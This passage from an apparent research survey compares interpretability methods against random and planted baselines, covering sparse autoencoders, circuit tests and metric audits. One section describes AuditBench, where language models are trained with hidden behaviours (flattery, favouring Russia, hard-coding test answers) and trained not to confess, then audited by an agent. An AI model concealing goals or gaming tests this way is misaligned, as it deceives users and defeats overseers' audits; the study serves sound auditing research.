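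Most of the SAEs had 73,728 directions and read the twelfth layer of Gemma-2-2B, a language model from Google. Korznikov and colleagues measured probing and editing as well as automated interpretability and the share of variance that the SAE explained. The probing score is the accuracy of a probe that reads a concept, such as a person's profession, from a single direction. The editing score measures whether changing selected directions can alter one fact without altering others. For example, after an edit the model should place Paris in Japan but still give "French" as the language of Parisians.

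In the paper's headline figures, restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing. No single restricted SAE achieved all three scores. The results below are averages over three runs of BatchTopK, one of the designs tested.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
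| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probing figure comes from the frozen decoder and the editing figure from the soft-frozen one. Guessing scores 0.50 on probing, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.69 is about a seventh of the trained SAE's gain over guessing.

Korznikov and colleagues say that their baselines "match" trained SAEs, but their appendix supports a weaker claim. Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama-3-8B, trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With no real differences, a 5% threshold would have produced about three significant results in the 60 probing and editing comparisons. The restricted SAEs come surprisingly close on several measures, but training the whole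 SAE usually helps.

The soft-frozen decoder also keeps more learned information than its name suggests. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that in a space of 2,304 dimensions, it is practically impossible for any of the random starting points to lie within the permitted distance of a given feature. But a direction can partly represent a feature without matching it. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a learned component of 0.6, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, whereas two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The editing score falls as the minimum similarity to the starting point rises, from 0.73 at 0.8 to 0.71 at 0.9, 0.68 at 0.95 and 0.56 when the directions cannot move at all.

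The interpretability result needs a similar qualification, because the score depends on when a direction is active, and the encoder determines that. With a trained encoder, the score can be high even if the decoder's directions are nearly random. With a random encoder, only about 30% of directions scored above 0.7, on a test where guessing gives 0.5. Korznikov and colleagues are still right that a high score cannot validate the directions themselves.

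### When the true directions are known

The same researchers tested SAEs on artificial activations whose true directions they knew. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each activation from about 20 of them. They then trained SAEs of the matching size and sparsity, with 3,200 directions and about 20 active at a time. They counted a true direction as recovered if one of the SAE's directions had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

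When all the true directions were equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. BatchTopK, for example, found 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which allows a fixed number of active directions for each activation, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, some directions were much more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered only 7–9%. Almost all the directions they found were common ones.

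An SAE can reconstruct activations without learning the true directions because there are 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions. Many different combinations of 20 directions come close to the same activation, so a low reconstruction error is not enough to determine which combination produced that activation.

TopK did not repeat its success on Gemma, where its frozen versions again scored close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its advantage arose only because the earlier data was artificial. That may be true, but their other results undermine the inference. If we cannot tell from the scores used on Gemma that an SAE has found the true directions, we also cannot tell from them that TopK failed to find them.

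### Later evidence on trained and random directions

Some later evidence suggests that trained directions contain something random ones lack. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a test by Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues of whether a few edits to an SAE's directions could reproduce the effect of changing the names in the two-name task. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. The survey adds that all the SAEs' editing scores at the other Gemma layer and in Llama clustered near 0.5, so the close scores there are weak evidence about whether training helps.

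*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) used an SAE's directions as the starting point for another algorithm that learns dictionaries. The initial recovery score was 0.87 when the algorithm started from a trained TopK SAE and 0.30 when it started from random directions. From random directions, it took about 50 rounds of learning to reach the level it reached in five from the SAE. Training had clearly moved the SAE's directions towards a good dictionary, although they were still a poor one by themselves.

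Other results support the sceptics. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary, without any training or text, directly from the unembedding matrix, the weights that convert a language model's final activations into scores for each possible next token. A probe using one direction from this dictionary reached 0.837 accuracy, compared with 0.891 for a trained SAE, and with 50 directions the two were equally accurate. This dictionary comes from the model's trained weights and is not random, so the comparison casts doubt on how much SAE training adds for probing, but not on whether the model has learned useful directions.

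Researchers have also begun to apply such controls to their own findings. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) used an SAE to detect changes that fine-tuning made to a language model. When its authors replaced the SAE's encoder with random directions, they could still detect the changes. They still claimed that fine-tuning leaves a trace, but concluded that the result was not evidence about the SAE's features.

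Comparisons between SAEs also depend on where researchers measure. To test how much a direction matters, they often switch it off at the token where it is most active and record how much the output changes. *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure* (Noël, 2026) points out that this token depends on the SAE. Noël trained six SAEs on Gemma-2-2B from the same starting point, including two with soft-frozen decoders. For a given direction, the most active token was the same in any two SAEs only 13.9% of the time. Apparent differences between the SAEs on individual directions accounted for 7.6% of the variance in the measurements, but this fell to roughly zero when Noël measured all the SAEs at the same tokens. This finding does not apply to Korznikov and colleagues' editing test, which works differently.

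### Circuits compared with random circuits

Circuit researchers had adopted a statistical test earlier. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) said that a circuit should preserve the model's performance on the task, include everything critical to it, and be as small as possible.

One of their tests compares the faithfulness of a proposed circuit with that of random circuits from the same model. Researchers choose the null hypothesis, which determines how demanding the test is. For example, the null hypothesis might be that the proposed circuit is less faithful than 90% of random circuits. If so, it should be less faithful in about 45 of 50 comparisons, and researchers can reject the hypothesis if the number is far lower. Rejecting it shows only that the circuit is not among the least faithful tenth. A more demanding test could require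 the circuit to be more faithful than 90% of random circuits.

Shi and colleagues tested six circuits from earlier research. The synthetic circuits, which researchers wrote into a model by hand, met the conditions. The circuits that researchers found in trained models met them to varying degrees.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this the closest earlier version of its own test. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) questions an earlier step, the search for the circuit. The usual search averages its scores over all the examples of a task and returns one circuit, which assumes without testing that the model performs the task in one way. Beating random circuits does not test that assumption, since both of the almost separate GPT-2 circuits that Chen and colleagues found would presumably beat random circuits of the same size.

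### Choosing a null model

Researchers have therefore used the word "random" for several different comparisons, each of which answers a different question.

| Null model | What it keeps | What a better score suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Network with all weights random | Architecture and word identity | Training the network made a difference |
| Trained embeddings, random layers | What the embeddings contain | The trained layers added something |
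| Trained network, shuffled labels | The network's activations | The probe found a real link to the labels |
| Trained network, SAE with random directions | Activations and a trained encoder | Learning the directions helped |
| Trained network, random circuits | The network's weights | The search found a better circuit than chance would |

*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026), written for models that analyse brain recordings, ties each control to one claim in this way. It also compares the models with stronger hand-designed features, because a model can look good only because its competitor was weak. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) uses two null models. One is an SAE with frozen random directions. The other is trained on random data with the same covariance as the real activations, and can show whether a result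 depends on any structure beyond that covariance.

A method can score high on a null model and still be correct. The probe that read coordinates from Pythia's embeddings detected information that was there. If a researcher claims only that a network's activations contain some information, a random network that preserves the same information does not refute the claim. It does undermine the further claim that the network computed the information. Rejecting the first claim because of a test designed for the second would be a false rejection.

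The chess experiments show that information in the input can easily be mistaken for something the network computed. Probes on a random network scored 0.89 at detecting whether a player could still castle, because the ability to castle is related to the number of moves played and to the transcript's notation. In the first layer of a trained network, where probes found little information about the board, SAEs scored 0.52 on reconstructing the board. The score fell to 0.01 when the researchers left out pieces still on their starting squares.

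A null model can also preserve too much. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* includes partially trained networks among its suggested null models. If a network acquires a mechanism early in training, a correct explanation should score well on both the partially trained network and the finished one, and the test would wrongly count that similarity against the explanation. Researchers can usually be confident that a fully random network lacks a learned mechanism, but they need independent evidence of this when the null model is closer to the trained network.

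## Experiments with a known correct answer

Researchers choose a null model because it lacks the mechanism they are looking for. They can also build a known mechanism into a network or its training data. They then know what a correct explanation should describe, which gives them a success criterion for that network even though they have no general one.

### Shortcuts planted in training data

In early experiments, researchers planted a shortcut in the training data, a feature that predicts the label but has nothing to do with the task. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, put every bird on a sky background and every dog in a bamboo forest. A network trained on these images could correctly classify 97% of the backgrounds when shown them without an animal. The researchers reasoned that a correct saliency map should highlight only the background.

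They compared maps for 190 images with two versions of the correct answer. The first assigned all the importance to the background. The second also weighted the background by the map that the same method gave for the background alone. VarGrad, which measures how much gradients vary across noisy copies of an image, came closest of 15 methods to the second version, with a similarity of 0.98. It came second to last on the first version, with 0.075, so planting the shortcut had not settled what a correct map of it should look like.

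In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) identified a more basic problem by showing that a network trained on the same images could also classify the animals without the backgrounds. The 97% figure showed that the network could use the background, but not that it ignored the animal. The experiment would therefore have counted a map that highlighted the bird as an error, even though the map might have been correct.

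To force a network to use the shortcut, Zhou and colleagues first assigned the labels at random, then added an artifact, such as a watermark, to the images with one of the labels. A network that ignores the artifact would average only 50% accuracy, so one that reaches 95% must be using it. They trained 100 networks on pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five artifacts, and 70% of them exceeded 95% accuracy. A correct map for those networks should place almost all of its score inside the altered area. SHAP did best, but on average it placed only 69% of its score in the altered area, which covered 40% of the image.

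The same method works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labeled positive and "a" in those labeled negative. One network classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. People sometimes read attention weights as attributions, but the articles received 8.6% of this network's total attention, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words.

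These answers are clear only because random labels leave the network a single useful feature. When Zhou and colleagues kept some of the original labels, a network could combine the watermark with the bird's appearance. They found no standard rule for dividing credit between the two, so they used Shapley values.

### When the network ignores the shortcut

A map that highlights a watermark is evidence about the network only if the map would look different for a network that ignored the watermark. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this with a hospital tag on images in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. Adding the tag to an image changed the prediction to the class linked to it more than 85% of the time in networks that relied on the tag, and less than 10% of the time in the others. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged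 images resembled a map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hand X-rays, network uses tag | Hand X-rays, network ignores tag | Dogs, network uses tag | Dogs, network ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

Guided Backpropagation was the best at highlighting a tag that the network used, but it also gave the strongest false alarms. In the dog experiment, the gradient's maps looked more like the planted answer when the network ignored the tag than when it used it. A high score against the planted answer was therefore poor evidence that a map described the network, so the experiment also needed a null model.

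The researchers also asked 200 people whether they would recommend each of several dog classifiers. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, participants did not clearly reject the faulty networks, whichever explanations they saw. With a warning, only those using TCAV clearly rejected them. TCAV measures how strongly a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, so it helps mainly people who already suspect the right shortcut. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure detection of unknown shortcuts and reaches more favorable conclusions about some methods.

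### Networks built to run a known algorithm

For circuits, researchers can build a whole algorithm into a network. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Researchers then know the circuit exactly, but the network is unlike a trained one in that, for example, most of its weights are zero.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, instead trained more realistic networks to run chosen algorithms. They started with a technique that assigns each step of the algorithm to a part of the network and rewards the network when interchange interventions on that part have the predicted effect. This did not ensure that the algorithm correctly explained the network. Suppose the algorithm computes 3x + 2, and the network adds three parts with values 3x + 2, x and −x. Only the first part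 is assigned to the algorithm, and swapping its value always has the predicted effect. The other two parts should not affect the output, but swapping the value of either one alone changes it.

Gupta and colleagues found stray effects like these in networks that had passed 100% of the interchange interventions on the assigned parts, so they added a training penalty for any change in output when they intervened on a part outside the circuit. They trained 86 networks this way. Parts outside the planted circuits now had little effect when the researchers swapped their values or replaced them with averages, but some still had an effect when set to zero, so even a planted circuit is correct only with respect to certain interventions. Gupta and colleagues say that the circuits may not be entirely true, but also that many researchers consider setting values to zero unreliable.

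Tests on planted circuits can still rank methods that other evidence could not separate. Gupta and colleagues ran five circuit-finding methods on 16 of their networks. ACDC, which intervenes on connections to see which ones matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep (p ≈ 0.0004). In an earlier comparison, based largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, the two had performed about equally well.

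### Do methods that pass failure tests find the planted answer?

Few studies have both run a failure test and compared explanations with a known correct answer. Adebayo and colleagues did both in 2020. In their randomization test on VGG-16, Guided Backpropagation failed and the gradient passed, as in 2018. On the planted backgrounds, however, the two methods scored almost the same, at 0.82 and 0.83 on the second version of the correct answer. The two tests used different networks, and the later experiment with hospital tags suggests that maps can highlight a planted feature because it stands out in the image.

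In *Data Representing Ground-Truth Explanations to Evaluate XAI Methods*, Amiri, Weber and colleagues (2020) generated data from known equations, such as a rule for approving loans, and trained two networks of different design on each of two datasets. LIME's explanations were about equally far from the correct ones for both networks (p = 0.979 and 0.661), which the researchers treated as a check of implementation invariance. But LIME rarely ranked all the features in the right order. This suggests that a method can be consistent and wrong, although two explanations can be equally far from the truth without being the same.

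*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) reports better agreement. It tested whether an explanation follows a gradual change in the data or the network, and it also used a planted background modelled on the 2020 experiment. A smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients beat the ordinary version on both. But Zhou and colleagues' objection would apply here too if the network could also recognise the objects.

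For circuits, the best comparison comes from Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. On ordinary language models, where nobody knows the correct circuit, they measured faithfulness:

f = [m(circuit) − m(empty circuit)] / [m(network) − m(empty circuit)]

Here m is how much higher the model scores the correct answer than the one that would be correct for an altered input. If f is 1, this difference is the same for the circuit as for the whole network. A method's error is the average distance between f and 1 over circuits of many sizes. Mueller and colleagues also trained a small network with a planted circuit for the two-name task. They used this network to measure recovery, the probability that a method ranks a connection in the circuit above one outside it.

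| Method | Faithfulness error on GPT-2 (0 is best) | Recovery of the planted circuit (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching: swap each connection and measure the effect | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Attribution patching: estimate that effect from one gradient | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Attribution patching with gradients averaged along a path of activations | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching with average activations instead of swapped ones | 0.29 | 0.78 |
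| Information flow: compare vectors without intervening | 0.42 | 0.71 |
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Exact patching was the most faithful method on GPT-2 but recovered the planted circuit less well than random scores did. Information flow's error was 14 times that of ordinary attribution patching, yet it recovered the circuit almost as well. However, the two columns come from different networks, and there is only one planted circuit. Exact patching is also slow, so Mueller and colleagues gave it fewer examples. It tests connections one at a time and may miss effects that appear only when several change together. The table gives a reason to distrust rankings based on faithfulness, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong.

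*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) avoids the problem of different networks by comparing circuits of the same size that the same method found for the same task. Sometimes the more faithful of two circuits did worse on new examples, so selecting by faithfulness would have discarded the better circuit that the search had already found. For one method, the more faithful circuit in these misranked pairs performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

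### Estimating how often wrong explanations pass

Planted answers can supply the error rates that a suite needs before anyone can work out what a run of passes is worth. Suppose researchers collect 200 candidate explanations of networks with planted mechanisms, of which 40 are correct. They run a failure test on all of them, and 38 of the correct ones and 48 of the wrong ones pass. The test falsely rejects 5% of correct explanations and passes 30% of wrong ones. If 10% of explanations are correct to begin with, a pass raises the probability to

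(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.3) ≈ 26%

The researchers can also count how often wrong explanations pass two tests together, which shows whether the second test adds anything to the first.

These rates depend on which wrong explanations the researchers collect. Random circuits are easy to reject, but a circuit missing one redundant pathway is much harder. In the networks where Gupta and colleagues found stray effects, it was false that only the assigned parts affected the output. That claim still passed every interchange intervention on those parts, so the pass rate for that kind of error was 100%.

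The rates must also hold for ordinary networks. If wrong explanations of those networks passed 60% of the time instead of 30%, the same pass would raise the probability to only about 15%.

### Models with hidden behaviours

In a more realistic experiment, researchers plant a behaviour in a large language model and investigators try to discover it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and three of four teams of investigators found the objective. People cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent as the investigator in *AuditBench*.

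Researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They trained each behaviour in using either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to confess. This produced 56 models. An agent could chat with a model and use one additional tool before making ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. It succeeded if any guess was right.

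With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The most effective tool, which did not look inside the model, generated many varied text openings for the model to continue and raised the rate to 58.0%. Tools that did look inside raised the average on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but SAEs contributed little on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case. The agent discovered a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. With each of three other tools, it succeeded in 14 or 15. The model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, so this result may overstate how much the SAE helps.

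A tool's output can be true even when the success rate is low. One model cheated on programming problems by hard-coding the answers to tests, and the SAE found directions related to the format of competitive programming problems. The agent had this relevant clue but asked general questions about puzzles and code instead of following it up. Rejecting the SAE's description because of this failure would have been a false rejection. The scoring is also lenient, since the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

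### Practical tasks and simple baselines

Researchers can also compare an explanation method with a simpler one on a task with a measurable outcome. Google DeepMind did this with its SAE classifier, which had disappointing results. Mueller and colleagues also made such a comparison when they tried to change one fact in a network's representation of a city, such as the continent, without changing the country or language. They learned which values in the network to swap, choosing from either an SAE's directions or individual neurons.

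On Gemma-2, the swaps for a city's continent had the intended effect 64% of the time with SAE directions and 66% with neurons. In multiple-choice questions, the swaps for the position of the correct answer worked 51% of the time with SAE directions and 63% with neurons. A method that learned new directions for each variable reached 75% for the continent and 77% for the answer position. Mueller and colleagues note that SAEs also performed poorly compared with simple methods in AxBench, a benchmark for steering a model's output.

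These results are good evidence against choosing an SAE for such tasks, but weaker evidence that its directions are wrong. SAEs do not reconstruct activations perfectly, and Mueller and colleagues left the part the SAE missed unchanged in every swap. Any information about the continent in that part would have counteracted the edit, even if every SAE direction were accurate.

Later entries to the benchmark located variables much better, and *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) credits non-linear methods with substantial improvements. But Sutter and colleagues used flexible non-linear maps to fit an algorithm to networks that had learned nothing, so a higher score on the benchmark could reflect either a better explanation or a map that computes more of the algorithm itself.

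### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

Experiments with planted answers all rely on a weak inference from mechanisms that people built to mechanisms that arise in ordinary training. Gupta and colleagues argue that their small networks are a best case for explanation methods, and that methods that fail there will not succeed on large models. On this view, the experiments can show that a method will fail on real networks, even if they can't show that it will succeed. *AttributionLab* (2023) makes a similar case for testing methods on synthetic data before anyone relies on them.

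A method's failure may not always transfer to ordinary networks either, since it might result from how researchers planted the circuit. Gupta and colleagues noticed that their networks had unusually small gradients, possibly because they had trained the networks until they matched the algorithm perfectly. The small gradients could explain why some gradient methods did badly on these networks.

*AuditBench* gives direct evidence that the way a behaviour is planted affects how often the agent succeeds. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had weaker training against confession, compared with 22.2% on models that had learned it from conversations and had stronger training against confession. Both groups used the same base model and the same 14 behaviours. On the second group, the agent did worse with 9 of the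 12 tools than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that all their models may be too easy to audit, because brief training on one behaviour leaves concentrated traces, whereas a behaviour that emerges during ordinary training may be more diffuse.

Researchers can partly test the inference by comparing planted and ordinary networks that perform the same task. Gupta and colleagues did this for 11 tasks, removing the components that ACDC classified as unimportant and measuring how accuracy changed. Their planted networks behaved more like ordinary ones than Tracr's did. This supports using them in place of Tracr's, but the ordinary networks were also tiny and performed one task each.

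Researchers may not know whether the mechanism they are looking for exists in a large model. Mueller and colleagues looked for the step in addition where a model carries the one. They appeared to find it in Llama when they used pairs of sums that differed only in the carry, but in those pairs the tens digit of the answer always changed with the carry. When they used random pairs, they no longer found it. Llama may not carry the one, or it may store the carry in a form that their methods could not detect. In a network with a planted carry, the same result would have shown that their methods had missed it.

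Researchers can use known biology to partly check explanations of networks that nobody built to have a particular mechanism. For example, they train networks to predict where transcription factors bind. These are proteins that attach to DNA, often at short patterns called motifs. *Position: Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (ICML 2026) reports a benchmark in which different methods often gave contradictory explanations of the same prediction and could miss known motifs. A missed motif doesn't prove an explanation wrong, because the network might have predicted binding from something else. But if two methods are meant to answer the same question about one prediction and they disagree, at least one is wrong, whatever the network learned. The paper recommends that researchers report failures systematically, as clinical trials report adverse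 events.

### Useful explanations that are false

Judging explanations by their usefulness avoids some of these problems. A developer who wants to find hidden behaviours can count how many each tool helps to find, without deciding what counts as a correct explanation of a language model. Comparing each tool with a simple baseline also avoids crediting it with what anyone could have learned by chatting with the model. This may be all the developer needs to choose between tools.

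But usefulness depends on the cases people happen to encounter. Suppose every network at a hospital relied on the tag in its X-rays. An engineer there would find Guided Backpropagation the most useful method in the table because it highlights the tag most clearly. From its maps, the engineer would correctly conclude each time that the network relied on the tag. The maps would also highlight the tag, though less strongly, for a network that ignored it, and the engineer would discover this problem only after rejecting a sound network.

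## Tests of the tests

A ranking of explanation methods can be no better than the metric that produced it, and metrics can be as faulty as methods. Some researchers have therefore started to audit the metrics, but they face the original problem again because they can't compare a metric's scores with the true quality of the explanations it scored.

### Reliability without a correct answer

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) borrowed a distinction from psychological testing. A test is valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, and reliable if it gives consistent results. They had no correct saliency maps to compare against, so they could not check validity. Instead they checked reliability, which they considered necessary for validity.

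They trained a classifier on small photographs and evaluated maps from four attribution methods and an edge detector. One metric, like Binder and colleagues' occlusion test, replaces the highest-scoring parts of the image first. A second replaces the lowest-scoring pixels first, which should make the output fall slowly. The two metrics ranked the methods in opposite orders. The edge detector was among the best on the second metric, even though it ignores the network. It gives low scores to uniform areas, and replacing those with the average colour removes little information.

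The rankings also varied from image to image. On a scale where 1 means the same ranking for every image and 0 means chance, no metric scored above 0.48, and researchers usually want at least 0.65. Tomsett and colleagues concluded that the metrics were unreliable. But this check assumes that the best method is the same for every image. If one method is more faithful for frogs and another for ships, a perfect metric would rank the methods differently for each, and the check would wrongly reject it. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) also treats a consistent ranking as the ideal, but for convenience, because a single ranking makes it easier to choose a method.

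*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023) introduced MetaQuantus, which tests how a metric responds to changes in the image or the network. After a small change that doesn't alter the predicted class, the metric's scores and its ranking of methods should stay nearly the same. After a disruptive change that alters the predicted class, the scores should change and get worse. MetaQuantus averages four such checks into a score between 0 and 1. On ImageNet, ten metrics scored between 0.48 and 0.70. Metrics that check whether a map highlights the labelled object responded only weakly to disruptive changes, possibly because almost any map overlaps a large object.

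The weight randomization test scored 0.697, the second highest of the ten, although Binder and colleagues showed that noise does well on it. MetaQuantus could not detect this fault because it never checks whether high scores go to correct explanations. Even a metric that ignored the explanation and reported only the probability the network gives to its originally predicted class should do well on all four checks. That probability would barely move after a small change and would fall after a disruptive one, and all methods would stay tied. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues themselves warn that a reliable metric is not necessarily valid.

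Chan and colleagues proposed a check that would catch that metric. According to *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023), they measured how well a metric separates real methods' explanations from random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best. The check assumes that real methods' explanations are more faithful than random ones, which is part of what the metrics are supposed to test.

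### Metrics for descriptions of neurons

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, audited metrics for short descriptions, such as "pets", of single neurons or SAE directions. In their framework, a metric computes a score from two lists, one of how active the neuron is on each input and one of whether the description fits that input. They wrote 18 metrics in this form, including those used in almost all the earlier studies they reviewed.

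In their example, a neuron is active on pictures of two dogs and a cat but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall is the share of the activating pictures that fit the description. Precision is the share of the fitting pictures that activate the neuron. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pictures that both activate the neuron and fit the description, divided by the number that do at least one.

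| Description | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot tell "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot tell "pet" from "dog" or "cat". Only IoU singles out the correct description.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this observation into two failure tests. The missing labels test deletes a random half of the correct description's labels, which makes the description too narrow. The extra labels test doubles the number of labels by adding them to random inputs, which makes it too broad. A metric passes each test if its score falls by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons. The researchers ran both tests on trained vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

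They then ran a check on neurons whose correct descriptions they knew, such as those in a classifier's final layer, where each neuron stands for one class. This check measures how consistently a metric scores correct descriptions above incorrect ones. The table gives results for six of the metrics. The first two columns of figures show how often the score fell for neurons in trained models.

| Metric | Missing labels | Extra labels | Known neurons (1 is best) |
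|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |

Only correlation, IoU, F1 (which combines precision and recall), cosine similarity and AUPRC (which summarises precision and recall over many thresholds) clearly passed. The failures include some of the most widely used evaluations. In one, researchers show people the inputs that most activate a neuron and ask whether a description fits them, which amounts to measuring recall. OpenAI's evaluation used correlation on a sample that combined the most activating inputs with random ones. Correlation failed on this kind of combined sample, though it passed on an ordinary random one.

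Most of the failures occurred because neurons are rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active on 5 of 10,000 inputs and the description fits exactly those five. Adding five wrong labels lowers accuracy from 1 to 0.9995, too small a drop for accuracy to pass the test, while IoU falls from 1 to 0.5.

Results on the known neurons suggest that the two tests are a useful but imperfect guide. Most of the metrics that passed were among the best performers, but precision came within 0.01 of IoU despite failing. Cosine similarity passed and came second overall, but it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation, a fault that neither test was designed to detect. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

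Even a sound metric can mislead if the test items reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Xupeng Chen, 2026) examined a form of automated interpretability in which a language model judges whether marked tokens in a passage fit a direction's description. The public site Neuronpedia had usually cropped its passages so that the most active token was in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 83.8% for the language models.

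Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks in inactive passages were at random positions instead, the rule's accuracy would be 88.0%. The language models also rarely followed the cue in the few items where it pointed to the wrong answer. The scores may therefore still reflect the descriptions, but a high score alone does not show this. Chen recommends reporting each score beside the best score a rule can achieve without the explanation, as a null model for the metric.

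### An audit of SAEBench

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six evaluations in SAEBench, the standard suite for comparing SAEs. Chanin asked five things of a metric:

- It should track an SAE's true quality where that quality is known.
- It should rise as the SAE trains.
- It should give nearly the same score when researchers repeat the evaluation with a different random seed.
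- It should differ between SAEs by much more than it fluctuates.
- It should rank SAEs in the same order when researchers change settings that are supposed to be interchangeable.

No single experiment could check all five, so Chanin used three: repeated evaluations of one SAE, evaluations of SAE snapshots taken during training, and evaluations of SAEs trained on artificial data with known features.

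Two of the evaluations failed repeatedly. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a probe trained to recognise doctors on texts in which every doctor is male, so it may rely on gender. Researchers switch off the N directions most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) starts with a probe for each of several professions. Researchers switch off the N directions that matter most to one probe and measure how much more its accuracy falls than the other probes' accuracy. An SAE should do well on both if it represents each concept with a few directions of its own.

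With N set to 500, both the TPP and SCR scores fell during training. TPP fell in all four SAEs at every setting of N from 50 upwards, and SCR fell in two of the four even at its usual setting of 10. TPP was also noisy. At N = 50, its average score was 0.094, and the scores of two SAEs evaluated once each would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be statistically reliable. For sae-probes, the most reliable evaluation, which trains probes on 113 datasets, a difference of 0.008 was enough.

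Chanin then trained four versions of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, with three random seeds for each. The version accounted for more than 20% of the variance in scores on only seven of 34 metrics. Noise alone would reach that level less than once in 1,000 times. Four of the seven were basic training statistics such as reconstruction error. The others were two settings of sae-probes and one score from RAVEL, a test of editing.

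The 34 metrics include 14 settings of TPP and SCR, so there are far fewer than 34 separate tests. The four versions might also be about equally good, in which case a correct metric should not separate them. The result shows that researchers can't use most of these metrics to choose between similar SAEs, but it doesn't show that the metrics are wrong about the SAEs' quality.

### Checking metrics against known features

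Repeating an evaluation can show that a metric is noisy, but not whether it measures the right thing. To test that, Chanin used *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), which generates artificial activations from 16,384 known feature directions in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation is a sum of about 34 of these directions. Some features are much more common than others, and many form hierarchies. For example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is.

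Chanin trained 35 SAEs with 4,096 directions each on this data. The main measure of an SAE's true quality paired its directions with the known ones and averaged the similarity of the pairs. Versions of probing correlated fairly well with this measure, at between 0.49 and 0.87 at the usual setting. TPP's correlation was about zero at its usual setting. SCR's was 0.65 at N = 10 but −0.64 at N = 500, where better SAEs tended to score worse. Even at N = 10, SCR ranked an ideal SAE, built from the true directions, below 11 of the 35 trained ones.

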